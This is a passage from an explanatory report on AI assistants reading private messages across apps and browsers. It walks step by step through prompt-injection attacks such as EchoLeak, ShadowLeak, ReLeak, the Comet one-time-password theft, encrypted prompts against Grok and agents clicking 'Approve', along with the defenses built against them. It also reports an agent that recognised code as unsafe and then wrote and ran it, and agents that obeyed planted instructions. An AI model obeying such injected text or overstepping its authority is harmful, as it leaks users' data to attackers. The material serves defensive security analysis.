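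Nothing requires a developer to limit what a declared action exposes, so a developer may choose to expose nearly everything. The email search in Google's example accepts any query and returns a list of matching summaries. An agent, or an attacker who had taken control of it, could call the search repeatedly and collect summaries of a large part of the mailbox.

The developer's control also ends when the result leaves the app. On Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones, a user can ask Gemini for pictures of their cat. Gemini calls a function in Samsung's Gallery app and displays the photos in its own window. McCullough notes that the user can then send them to friends. The Gallery app's developer chose to let Gemini retrieve the photos, but can't control whether the user sends them on. This resembles what has always happened after someone shares a photo, except that a model now helps choose the photo.

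Apple lets Siri ask the user to confirm actions with consequences, such as canceling an appointment. Cancio said that this protects people from unintended side effects, which he called a known risk with large language models. Siri treats content as private to the user by default, and may then skip the confirmation. It may change a personal appointment without asking, but ask before changing a lunch with colleagues. Siri relies on the app's developer to mark which items are shared with other people.

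Declared actions carry data in the other direction too. When EFF examined the link between Gemini and WhatsApp, a user could have Gemini write and send a WhatsApp message, and Google received the text before WhatsApp encrypted it. Signal didn't offer a Gemini link. Siri worked much the same way with WhatsApp at that time. If a user dictated a message, the words and the recipient's phone number went to Apple's servers before WhatsApp encrypted the message end to end. Apple told researchers that this was expected behaviour for apps using its older Siri framework. Apple said it didn't keep the transcript unless the user had opted in to helping improve Siri.

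Few apps offer enough functions for an agent to rely on functions alone. As of May 2026, Google was testing the connection between AppFunctions and Gemini with a limited group, although Gemini could already use functions in calendar, notes and task apps from several phone makers. Google presents screen automation as the way to do what these functions don't cover. When an app is available as a connected app, Gemini uses that connection instead of operating the screen.

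A developer who wants to limit what an assistant gets can declare a few narrow actions, which give it some access on the developer's terms. Refusing to declare any doesn't keep the assistant out, because it can still read the screen. As screen reading becomes more useful, developers gain less by refusing.

### Files on disk

Messaging apps store their history on the device, so an agent that could open those files would get years of conversation at once. On a phone, the kernel prevents one third-party app from opening another's files. The company that makes an OS-level agent also sets this restriction, so it could exempt its own agent. Whittaker warned that blocking screenshots doesn't stop assistants from retrieving content through the file system. She described this as a possibility and didn't claim that Siri or Gemini does it.

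Reading another app's saved data directly is much more practical on desktops. Many programs there still run with all the rights of the user who started them, so an agent with command-line access can often read what other programs have saved. A messenger can encrypt its own files, but this helps only if the agent can't also get the key.

Data collected by one route can become available by another, as happened with Recall, which Microsoft presented in May 2024. Security researchers who tried preview versions found that Recall kept the text it recognized on screen in an unencrypted database in the user's own folders. Any program the user ran, including malware, could copy that database, which included the text of messages from apps that had protected them properly.

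Microsoft postponed the release and redesigned the storage. In April 2025, it began a wide release for PCs with a dedicated AI chip. This version is off by default. It encrypts the pictures and the database, and opens them only after the user signs in with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN. Microsoft also moved the processing into memory that the rest of Windows can't normally read.

These changes made the archive considerably harder to steal, but they gave developers no say in whether their apps appeared in the screenshots. Signal began blocking Recall by default on Windows 11 in May 2025, after the redesign, according to *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026).

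### What leaves the device

The method an agent uses to access another app's data determines what it can get, but not where the data goes next. A function that runs on the phone can return its result to a model on a server. Google describes AppFunctions as executing locally, which is true of the functions but doesn't specify where their results are processed.

Recall recognizes text and searches its archive on the PC, and Microsoft says it doesn't receive the pictures. According to Apple's privacy page, a Siri AI request may run on the device or go to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for AI requests. Apple says it can't access the data there and doesn't keep it. The servers may then determine that the answer requires information from apps on the device. Apple gives no rule for predicting which requests will leave the phone. It also offers organizations no way to allow only the features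 that run on the device, as a product manager confirmed in *Apple Intelligence Management*, a discussion on Apple's developer forum.

Apple also receives some data outside that system. The device may send it the names and relationships of contacts, the names of installed apps, and the labels people have given to photos, alarms and reminder lists. Some of this can come from third-party apps that the user allows to work with Siri. Apple links the data to a random identifier instead of the user's account. The data consists of labels and preferences, not the text of conversations, but the name of a reminder list or an installed app can still be revealing.

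Gemini sends more data to its maker, Google. When a user taps a suggestion that Gemini shows over an app, Gemini uploads what is on the screen. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists screen content, contacts, call and message logs and information from connected apps among the data that Google collects. Human reviewers see some of this data, and Google asks users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. By default, Google deletes a user's activity after 18 months, but it keeps reviewed chats for up to three years. Even if a user turns off activity storage, Google keeps chats for 72 hours.

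This advice assumes that users know what they are entering. Someone typing a question can leave out a friend's secret, but someone asking about a screen shares everything on it, including the message just above the one they meant. Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* lists additional data protections for features that work in the background, such as Magic Cue, which offers information unprompted, but it does not state which steps happen on the phone.

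It is even less clear where Muse processes what it reads, and Whittaker's account doesn't cover this. She reported that even for Android and iOS, which have long privacy pages, Signal's developers had spent considerable time over several months on forensic investigations to learn what happens when an assistant accesses an app's data. She could say only that the data goes to "whatever local database or remote server" the agent is using at that moment. EFF's researchers had also searched the two companies' documentation and found no clear answers on how the companies store data or who can access it.

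This is a serious gap, because the phone's owner can't tell from the screen whether the phone discards a picture after a second or a company keeps it for months. Google has said that it will extend Android's privacy dashboard to show which assistants were active in the past 24 hours and which apps they used. The owner could then see that Gemini had used a messenger, but not which messages it had read.

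## Hidden instructions and misused authority

An agent already has permission to read a private chat and to use the internet, so it can leak the chat without breaking into anything. An attacker only has to get it to do both on the attacker's behalf. People used this trick on ordinary programs decades before language models existed.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could use a compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics. To let it save these, the engineers gave it permission to write to any file in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output. The operating system let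 the compiler overwrite the bills because the compiler had permission to write to that file.

The compiler had permission to access that file, even though the customer did not. When someone tricks a program into using legitimate authority that they lack, the program is called a confused deputy. In Hardy's words, the compiler "serves two masters". It had one authority from the customer who ran it and another from the engineers, and it had no way to specify to the operating system which one to use for a given file.

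Hardy found fault with each of the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to any file with the billing file's name, but other files in the directory were sensitive too. It could refuse to write to the whole directory, but some people might have a good reason to write there. The engineers added a system call that let the compiler state whose authority it was using, but soon found programs that needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is a token that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The customer would have had to supply a capability for the billing file, and didn't have one.

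### The same trick between phone apps

The app sandbox gives every app its own authority, but apps can still do things for one another. Permission re-delegation occurs when an app that has a permission performs a task for an app that lacks it, without involving the user. In *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011), Felt, Wang and colleagues surveyed 872 Android apps and found that 320 (37%) held a sensitive permission and also had a background component that any other app could call. That alone doesn't make an app vulnerable, so they looked more closely at the 16 apps that came with the phone, and built working attacks on five of them.

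One was the Settings app. When the user pressed a switch, the app's screen sent a message to another part of the app, which turned Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or location tracking on or off. That part accepted the same message from any app on the phone, so a game without the necessary permission could make Settings turn on the phone's GPS. Another was the clock app, which any other app could make ring and vibrate until the user killed it. In both cases the kernel kept the apps out of each other's files, as it was supposed to. Google's Android team confirmed and fixed several of the flaws.

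Felt and colleagues proposed a defense that reduces a program's permissions after it receives a message from a less privileged one. Their Android prototype stopped every attack they had found. The same rule would severely limit an AI agent. After reading a restaurant's web page, the agent would have only the permissions of an unknown website and could no longer write to the user's friends.

The rule also doesn't protect data the agent has already read. Felt and colleagues explicitly excluded the problem of a program passing on private data it obtained legitimately, which they could treat as a separate subject for phone apps. An agent with a chat in its context window already has such data and can pass it on.

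### Why a language model is easy to confuse

Hardy's compiler received the file name in a place meant for file names, but an agent's context window does not separate instructions from data in this way. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, that prompt injection through outside content "blurs the boundary between data and instructions".

Databases have a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field, and a poorly written program runs it. Developers can guard against this by checking that the input has the expected form, such as a date in a date field. Reddy and Gujral (2025) argue in *EchoLeak* that such checks can't reliably stop prompt injection, because ordinary language has no fixed form to check against.

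Reddy and Gujral recommend putting labels around text from outside and telling the model never to obey anything between them. This is only a partial remedy, because the labels are more text for the same model to interpret and no other part of the system enforces them. In contrast, the kernel enforces the sandbox regardless of how an app's request is worded.

An agent that ignored every instruction in outside content would be fairly useless. Suppose it is booking a restaurant for a user. If the user's friend writes "make it nine", the agent should change the booking. If the restaurant asks guests for a phone number on its page, the agent should probably give one. It has to work out whose wishes count for each part of the task, which human assistants also get wrong.

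Knowing who wrote an instruction is not enough to decide whether an AI agent should follow it. In December 2026, a developer on the Chinese forum V2EX reported that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool had started answering some ordinary queries with instructions for AI agents. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the text contained requests for the computer's login name, its public internet address, the address of the project's code repository and the agent's own operating instructions. The developer repeated the queries with a separate program and found a valid certificate for the company's domain. Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that it had sent the prompts, described them as a measure against suspected automated abuse, and promised to stop. No evidence has emerged that any agent complied. A perfect record of who wrote the text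 would have identified the company whose service the developer was using, but that company still wasn't entitled to the data.

Attackers can also succeed with less knowledge than before. The Tymshare customer had to know the billing file's name, but someone whose text reaches a language model can ask for whatever is most sensitive and leave the model to find it.

### Dinner with a hostile web page

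In the dinner errand, the agent reads the group chat to find out who can come, then opens the restaurant's page to book a table. Suppose somebody has added an instruction to the page that human visitors won't notice, telling any AI agent to include its user's recent messages with the booking. If the model follows the instruction, the messages go to the restaurant's website along with the name and time.

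Before the errand, only the people in the chat could read it. Once the agent opened the chat, the agent's software could read it too, as could a server if the model ran on one. After the booking, whoever controlled the website could also read it without any of the friends knowing, even though no technical rules had been broken.

| Rule or expectation | What happened |
|---|---|
| An app can't open another app's files | The browser never touched the messenger's files |
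| Reaching outside the sandbox requires a permission | The user had let the agent read messages and use the web |
| The system checks who makes each request | Every request came from the agent, which had the right to make it |
| The messaging service can't read messages | The messages crossed its servers as ciphertext |
| A person decides what moves between apps | Nobody looked at the booking request before it left |

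Only the expectation in the last row failed, and neither the sandbox nor the encryption enforces it. The user ID correctly identified the agent as the source of each request, as complete mediation requires. But the instruction to send the messages came from a stranger's web page, and the operating system doesn't record which text led an agent to make a request. Hardy's compiler had no way to specify whose authority it was using. The agent could be asked to specify this, but it would give the wrong answer if it had mistaken the web page's instruction for its user's.

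### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, had this weakness. They called the attack EchoLeak. Copilot could search an employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, as Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains. Only employees could use Copilot, but anyone in the world could send an employee an email. The attack went as follows:

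1. The attacker sent an email containing instructions. Microsoft had a filter to catch prompt injections, but the email never mentioned AI and read like a request to its human recipient, so the filter let it through.
2. Later, the employee asked Copilot an ordinary work question. Copilot searched for relevant material and put the attacker's email into the context window along with internal documents. To make this likelier, the researchers had written a long email that covered many common workplace topics.
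3. The model followed the email's instructions. It picked out the most sensitive information in the window and put it into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's software displayed the answer and loaded the image automatically. The request for the image carried the information to the attacker's server.

Two more safeguards should have stopped the last two steps. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common format. The software loaded images only from approved domains, but one approved domain belonged to a Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request. The email also included an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot didn't list it as a source. According to Reddy and Gujral, the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image.

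The attacker never gained access to Copilot or to any of the company's files. The attack leaked whatever was in the context window at that moment, such as the earlier conversation and the documents Copilot had fetched. That is much less than the whole mailbox, though the attacker didn't have to know what was in it. Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program to open files for it, which is the same problem Hardy described.

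Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the researchers published their findings on June 11. The public catalog of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no case in which anyone had used the flaw to steal customer data.

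Researchers took the data in EchoLeak while testing an attack, so Reddy and Gujral are a little too dramatic when they call it the first known case of someone weaponizing prompt injection to take data from a production system. The method was also not entirely new. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which a phishing email made the assistant collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link, which the victim then had to click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July. Willison (2025) saw the "lethal trifecta" at work again in EchoLeak and called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak's main advance was that it worked without a click, so users lost their last chance to notice the attack.

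A similar attack, called ShadowLeak, targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes reports. Deep Research could also read a user's Gmail account. The attack used an email with instructions to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The visit came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might have seen no trace of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there was again no public sign of victims.

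### The same assistant in 2026

On December 3, 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three more ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without a click. The work was done by the team that discovered EchoLeak, who had joined the security company Cato Networks when Cato bought Aim. All three attacks began with an email that the victim never had to open, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). Copilot read the email while answering a later question and followed the instructions inside.

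The first attack again used an image, this time with help from Microsoft's Bing service. The other two didn't need the victim's browser. In one, Copilot saved an office document containing a link with confidential data in it, and the data leaked when Microsoft's background systems processed the file. In the other, Copilot ran Python code that sent the data straight to an outside server. Microsoft had meant to block such code from the network, but the researchers got around the restriction. Microsoft rated this flaw critical, with a score of 8.6.

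Cato reported the flaws between July 29 and August 20. Microsoft fixed the code problem on September 17 and the other two in November, and Cato knows of no affected customers. But Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. It sells protection for AI systems, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but other researchers also kept finding leaks in Copilot. In June, the security company Varonis published SearchLeak, which could take emails, security codes and files after one click, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails*. In August, Varonis published CoSnitch, which used malicious links and also planted false entries in the assistant's memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Microsoft patched both.

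Researchers tend to test products that many companies use, so these findings don't show that Copilot is worse than its rivals. They do suggest why patching hasn't ended the problem. The fixes for EchoLeak blocked particular ways of sending data out, but the model still followed instructions in emails, so every new feature that could send data, such as saving documents or running code, gave attackers another way to steal it.

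Official severity scores don't help much in judging whether security is improving. Microsoft scored EchoLeak higher than the US database did, but it scored SearchLeak lower, at 6.5 against 7.5. Microsoft's SearchLeak score accounts for the fact that the user must click for the attack to work, while the database's score is based on the attack needing no user action.

### Whether better models will solve the problem

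On one view, prompt injection is a weakness of immature models that will fade as they improve. That is a reasonable hope for clumsy attacks, because a model that understands its task better is more likely to notice a request that doesn't belong to it. For example, a sufficiently sensible model should realize that a restaurant has no use for its guests' private messages.

But the abilities that make a model useful also help the attacker. Ravia writes that GPT-4, the model behind Copilot, was so good at its job that it was also "extremely capable of following complex unstructured attacker instructions". In an attack from August 2026, Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security company Adversa, put encrypted instructions on a web page together with the key. Safety filters that scan text without decrypting it failed to detect them. When a user asked Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company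 xAI, to summarize the page, it decrypted the instructions, followed them and sent the user's personal data to an outside address. The attack would have failed on a model too weak to decrypt the text. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported that Grok was still leaking data two months after the developers had learned of the flaw.

Recognizing danger doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse, either. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests of commercial agent products at IBM Research in 2025. In one, the testers openly asked an agent for code that would give an outsider control of the machine the agent was running on. The model identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote it and ran it anyway. This wasn't a case of injection, and newer models may well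 behave better. Still, a developer who relies on the model's judgment needs the model to act on it every time.

### Attackers who keep trying

A low success rate is reassuring only if the attacker has few attempts. If a model obeys an injected instruction with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 1%, that chance is about 10% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. Reducing *p* to 0.1% lowers the chance for a hundred attempts to about 10%. A thousand attempts raise it back to 63%, and an attacker can afford that many because emails cost almost nothing to send.

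Real attempts aren't independent. A model that rejects one email will probably reject a close copy, so the formula overstates the danger from an attacker who keeps sending the same thing and understates the danger from one who adapts. The researchers who discovered EchoLeak changed their approach each time a safeguard got in the way. They worded the email for a human reader to get past the filter, wrote the link in a form that Copilot didn't recognize, and found a Microsoft service to fetch the image that the browser wouldn't load. A test that replays old attacks against a newer model leaves out this adaptation, so it can make the protection look much better than it is.

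Some products even help attackers practice. The other agent that Eykholt and colleagues tested proposed fixes for bugs in software projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Anyone who could report a bug could hide instructions in the report. The agent posted detailed feedback even when an injection failed, so an attacker could refine the wording on their own project before trying it on someone else's. The testers took control of the agent's server this way and could reach copies of other customers' code there. The agent ran on open-source models, so the result doesn't measure how well the strongest models of late 2026 would resist, but attackers could practice this way whichever model the agent used.

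Filters have the same problem. Ravia points out that good collections of real prompt injections are scarce, while the attacks can use almost any topic, tone or language. Even if a company trains its filter on every attack it has seen, an attacker who can test against the filter will look for a new one that gets through.

### Approval and other limits

Like the model, users can miss an injection. The GitHub agent's developers expected users to catch them, and told the testers that a user who asked the agent to work on a bug report was consenting to "any and all actions performed by the agent". But the testers had hidden their instructions in the report's formatting, so the project's owner saw a harmless bug report on screen while the model received the full text. Eykholt and colleagues concluded that user approval "is not a reliable security boundary".

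They are right about asking users to approve what goes in. Users are harder to fool when they approve what goes out, provided they see exactly what the agent is about to send and to whom. In the dinner errand, the user would have spotted the messages by glancing at the booking request. But software also sends data in ways people don't think of as sending. In EchoLeak, the data left in a request for an image, which a prompt before each outgoing email wouldn't have caught.

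The alternative is to limit in advance what an agent can send after reading untrusted content. Reddy and Gujral recommend this alongside better filters, and report that Microsoft added options that keep Copilot from using outside emails in some situations, though this makes its answers less complete. OpenAI offers a Lockdown Mode that restricts what ChatGPT can do. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reported that in November 2026 researchers got chat data out despite these restrictions, through a flaw in how ChatGPT previewed web content. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

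The Lockdown Mode failure is still easier to manage than a model that obeys strangers. Engineers can find the faulty preview code, fix it and test the fix. They cannot fix a model's tendency to follow instructions in the same way, because the user depends on that tendency. Developers therefore have good reason to keep improving their models' resistance to injected instructions, but also to design agents on the assumption that some injections will succeed.

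## Agents in the web browser

People do much of their banking, mail and messaging in a web browser, so an agent that works there can reach many of their accounts through a single program. Browsers have long had a counterpart to the app sandbox called the same-origin policy, which generally stops scripts on one website from reading data from another. The policy still works against those scripts, but it doesn't apply to agents.

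### The same-origin policy

When a user logs in to a bank's website, the bank gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each request so that the bank recognizes the user. Web pages can also contain scripts, which are programs that the browser runs. Without safeguards, a script on a malicious page open in another tab could request the bank's account page, the browser would attach the cookie, and the script could read the balance.

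The same-origin policy prevents a script on another site from reading a bank's page, even when the user is logged in to the bank. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an origin as the combination of a page's scheme (such as http, or its encrypted form https), host name and port number. The browser gives each script the origin of the page it runs on, and each piece of data the origin of the page it came from. A script can read data only if their origins match exactly, so the http and https versions of a page can't read each other's data.

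The rule also applies within a page. Many pages contain iframes, which display pages from other sites, often advertisements. A script in an advertisement can't read the page around it.

Users can move data themselves, for example by copying an account number from the bank's page and pasting it into a form elsewhere. Under the policy, this counts as the user's own decision.

### Why an agent falls outside the rule

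The browser has no origin to check an agent against, because the agent doesn't run as a script on one of the pages. The agent reads pages as the user sees them, including pages behind a login, and it clicks and types as the user would. If it copies an account number from a bank's site into a form on another site, the second site receives what looks like the user's own typing. A hostile page that can't run code against the bank's site can still contain plain-English instructions for the agent to fetch the number.

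The agent's context window also carries data from one site to the next. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes four trust zones in an agentic browser: the agent's chat, the servers that run its model, the websites the user visits, and the rest of the internet. The same-origin policy separates the websites from one another, but the agent exchanges data with all four zones.

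A browser agent can move data between sites even without an attacker. Wang and colleagues tested BrowserOS, an open-source browser with an agent, on a page that embedded another site's page in an iframe. They asked the agent to summarize what it saw and write the summary into a text box. In every run, it copied private data from the iframe into the outer site's text box. No data crossed when the agent visited the two sites one after the other and neither contained planted instructions.

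### Comet and the one-time password

In August 2025, the browser company Brave published an attack on Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, explain that they found it while comparing other products with their plans for Brave's own assistant. The attack took these steps:

1. The attacker posts a comment on Reddit, with instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag.
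2. The user opens the discussion and clicks Comet's button for summarizing the page.
3. The agent follows the instructions to the user's Perplexity account page and reads the email address there.
4. It opens Perplexity's login page with an extra dot after the domain name. The browser treats this as a different site, where the user isn't logged in, so the agent can request a one-time password by email.
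5. It opens Gmail, where the user is logged in, and reads the password.
6. It posts the address and the password as a reply on Reddit, and the attacker can take over the Perplexity account.

The user clicked once, to get a summary. No script read another site's page, so the same-origin policy had nothing to block. The attack even used the extra dot to exploit how strictly browsers tell sites apart.

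Brave reported the flaw on July 25. Perplexity released a fix two days later, but Brave found it incomplete. On August 13, a second fix seemed to work, and Brave published the details a week later. Brave then found that attacks of this kind were still possible and reported the problem again. Brave competes with Perplexity, but Perplexity acknowledged the flaw.

### What seven browsers allowed

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington tested seven products in January and February. They examined what each agent could reach if a page fooled it, and mostly left aside how easily a page could do so.

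| Agent | Reads iframes from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Reads passwords shown as dots | Types into pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas (Agent Mode) | Yes | No | Yes, in logged-in mode | Yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | No | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No | No |
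| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords |

An agent that can both read another site's content and type into a page has the abilities needed to steal that content. Four of the seven agents could do both. On Atlas, OpenAI's browser, the researchers got a page to steal the contents of an iframe inside it, and an iframe to steal the contents of the page around it. The second attack is more worrying, because sites that hold secrets usually don't let other pages embed them, but many pages embed advertisements in iframes.

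Claude for Chrome can also run its own scripts on any page. A successful prompt injection could run an attacker's code inside a bank's page, which the same-origin policy is meant to prevent. But Claude, Gemini and Comet all refused the researchers' simple test instructions.

Some agents also retained information from other pages they had read. Comet collected the favorite animals of a fictional Alice from several test pages and listed them correctly. A fake bank site could plant a false phone number in such a memory, and the agent might repeat it weeks later as the bank's own. The agent wouldn't have to obey any instruction for this to work.

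OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection. In the basic test, the user had told the agent to follow the page's instructions. According to the University of Washington, Perplexity also declined the report, and Anthropic and Firefox didn't respond. Roesner described good exchanges with Google, Microsoft and Brave.

OpenAI's objection was reasonable, but Wang and colleagues addressed it in tests published in June 2026. The user asked only for ordinary tasks, first on a page with private data and then on a page with planted instructions. In total, Atlas wrote the private data into the second page in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet did so in 92 of 150 when it used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The pages were imitations. Each pairing of sites had only three runs, so the totals are more reliable than the results for any one pairing.

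OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on August 9, 2026, and directed users to its desktop app and an extension for Chrome. OpenAI's agents still work in browsers.

### How browser makers limit their agents

Google published the most detailed design on December 8, 2025. As Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes it, Chrome applies several checks when a user gives Gemini a task:

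1. The planning model proposes sites to use. A separate gating function, which never sees web content, decides which are relevant. The agent may only read some of these sites, and may also click and type on others.
2. Chrome withholds content from all other origins, including advertisements in iframes.
3. The model proposes an action. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, sees a description of the action but not the web page, and rejects the action if it doesn't serve the user's request.
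4. If the model has written a web address itself, Chrome opens it only if it is a known public one, because an address can carry stolen data.
5. A classifier scans each page for injected instructions and can stop the agent from acting on them.
6. The agent asks the user before opening a banking or medical site on Google's list, and before signing in with a saved password. It also tries to ask before purchases, payments and messages.

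This design should stop an attack like the one on Comet, because an agent doesn't need to open Gmail to summarize a Reddit page. Keeping the critic away from web pages is also sensible, since instructions on a page can't reach it directly, but it leaves the critic with less information about the task than the planner has.

Google's first version kept only one list of sites, on which the agent could both read and act. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also found it unclear how Google decides that a site is relevant, and whether a malicious page could influence the decision. In their tests, Gemini still read iframes from other sites, though a request for a summary may not have gone through the new checks.

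OpenAI gave Atlas a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's accounts. This is a strong protection, because an agent that isn't logged in to the user's bank can't read the balance, even if a page tricks it. But many tasks require an account, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Atlas stayed in logged-in mode once the user had switched to it. Atlas also had a Watch Mode, which Fortune (2025) described as a way to keep users aware of what the agent does on sensitive sites. Anthropic blocked Claude for Chrome from some sensitive sites, such as banks.

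### When the agent clicks "Approve"

Websites have their own confirmation screens, and an agent can click those too. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested this in October with agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of a page about exporting billing data. A two-sentence note on the page said that the export was blocked until someone cleared an access review. The agent followed the link, pressed "Approve access" and gave an outside company's app access to the user's account. In the other scenario, the agent registered a stranger's web address to receive the account's future billing events.

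The attack succeeded in all 73 runs without a defense. With a harmless note in its place, the agents did not take the action in any of 92 runs. Hossen then told Claude Haiku 4.5 that page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorize an approval, but 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded. A server check that compared each request with what the user's task had authorized rejected the request in all 70 runs, although the agents attempted the action every time.

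Hossen's test server asked for no password or second confirmation, and two models can't represent all agents. Still, the results show that a confirmation meant for a person has to appear in the browser's own window, which the agent can't operate, because the agent may be able to click a button on a web page itself.

### Guards that compare sites

Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard, which extends the same-origin policy to agents. It records the origin of everything the agent reads and prompts the user before the agent writes data from one origin into a page from another. On their own benchmark, it cut violations to zero and slowed the browser by 2% to 6%.

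Four months later, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, tested SOPGuard on 28 imitation websites with 56 attacks. With five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, between 53% and 73% of the attacks succeeded. These are worst-case figures, because for most of the attacks the researchers assumed that an attacker whose instructions reached the model could choose the model's next actions. The figures therefore measure how much SOPGuard stops once an attacker controls the model, not how often attackers gain that control.

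SOPGuard did badly because 26 of the 56 attacks stayed within one site. For example, an agent might post a user's confidential account details in a public comment on the same site, and no data would cross between origins. The guard also doesn't block harmful actions that don't move data, such as an unwanted purchase. Banning all data transfers between sites would block useful work, because 22 of the 56 ordinary tasks required them, including copying laptop specifications from several shops into a note-taking app.

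Six of the attacks used false information instead of instructions, and the researchers let the models respond normally to these. Without any defense, the attacks succeeded in 40% to 80% of runs, depending on the model. Six scenarios are a small sample, but false information alone can evidently lead an agent to do what an attacker wants.

Released products also remained vulnerable to attack. Horne (2026), in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*, reported that in June 2026 the security company LayerX got all six AI browsers it tested to leak sensitive data by presenting instructions as the rules of a game. Most of the browsers' makers hadn't fixed the problem by the end of the month. In September, Ofonagoro (2026), in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*, described how malicious browser extensions could manipulate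 the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome.

### Web mail

Web mail is a hard case for all these defenses, because one trusted site displays text written by anyone who knows the user's address. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives an example from December 2025. A model that OpenAI had trained to search for attacks on Atlas planted an email in a test user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the reply.

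OpenAI responded by training a new version of the agent's model against such attacks and giving it to all Atlas users. It also strengthened other safeguards, but wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

Limiting which sites an agent may act on can't prevent the resignation letter. The agent has to read mail and click and type to set up the reply, so the mail site must be on the permitted list. The stranger's instructions arrive on that same site, and a page's origin identifies only the site that served it, not who wrote the text. The private messages and the button for sending them out are on that site too.

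Of the other defenses, logged-out mode would prevent the attack, but only by keeping the agent out of the mailbox. Google's check on web addresses wouldn't apply, because an email can carry data out without a web address. The critic has a good chance of catching the attack, since a resignation has nothing to do with an out-of-office reply. A user who had to confirm the message before it was sent would surely notice.

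A broader request is harder to protect. Suppose the user asks the agent to answer all unread mail, and one message, apparently from an accountant, asks for last month's bank statement. Finding the statement and sending it both fit the user's request, so the critic is unlikely to block either step. If the confirmation is one of twenty, the user may approve it without reading it closely. OpenAI sensibly advises against broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", but many people want an agent for that kind of task.

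Browser-based messengers have the same weakness, because the page shows messages from friends, businesses and strangers under a single origin.

A defense for web mail has to distinguish between parts of a page. Zverev and colleagues point out that this is easier when an agent gets its mail through a dedicated tool, because the tool provides the sender and recipients as separate fields, which software can check before the model sees the text. In a browser, the agent gets the whole page, and only the mail service can reliably mark which words came from a stranger.

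## What counts as an end, and whose consent is needed

End-to-end encryption is meant to guarantee that only the sender and the intended recipients can read a message. When Ben's agent reads a message from Ana, that guarantee holds only if the agent counts as part of Ben's end of the conversation. Encryption can't determine whether it does, because the agent reads the message after Ben's phone has decrypted it. In a paper released in December 2024 and revised in March 2025, Knodel and colleagues, specialists in cryptography, AI and law at New York University and Cornell, tried to define what counts as part of an end.

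### The definitions

Five of their terms matter most for agents:

- An *endpoint* is a sender or recipient, together with the device or devices that this person has authenticated with the messaging app.
- A computation is *endpoint-local* if it takes place entirely on the user's physical device. A private container in the cloud doesn't qualify, even if it serves only one user.
- A *third party* to a message is anyone who is neither its sender nor an intended recipient. The messaging company is a third party, and so is any contractor it hires to process messages.
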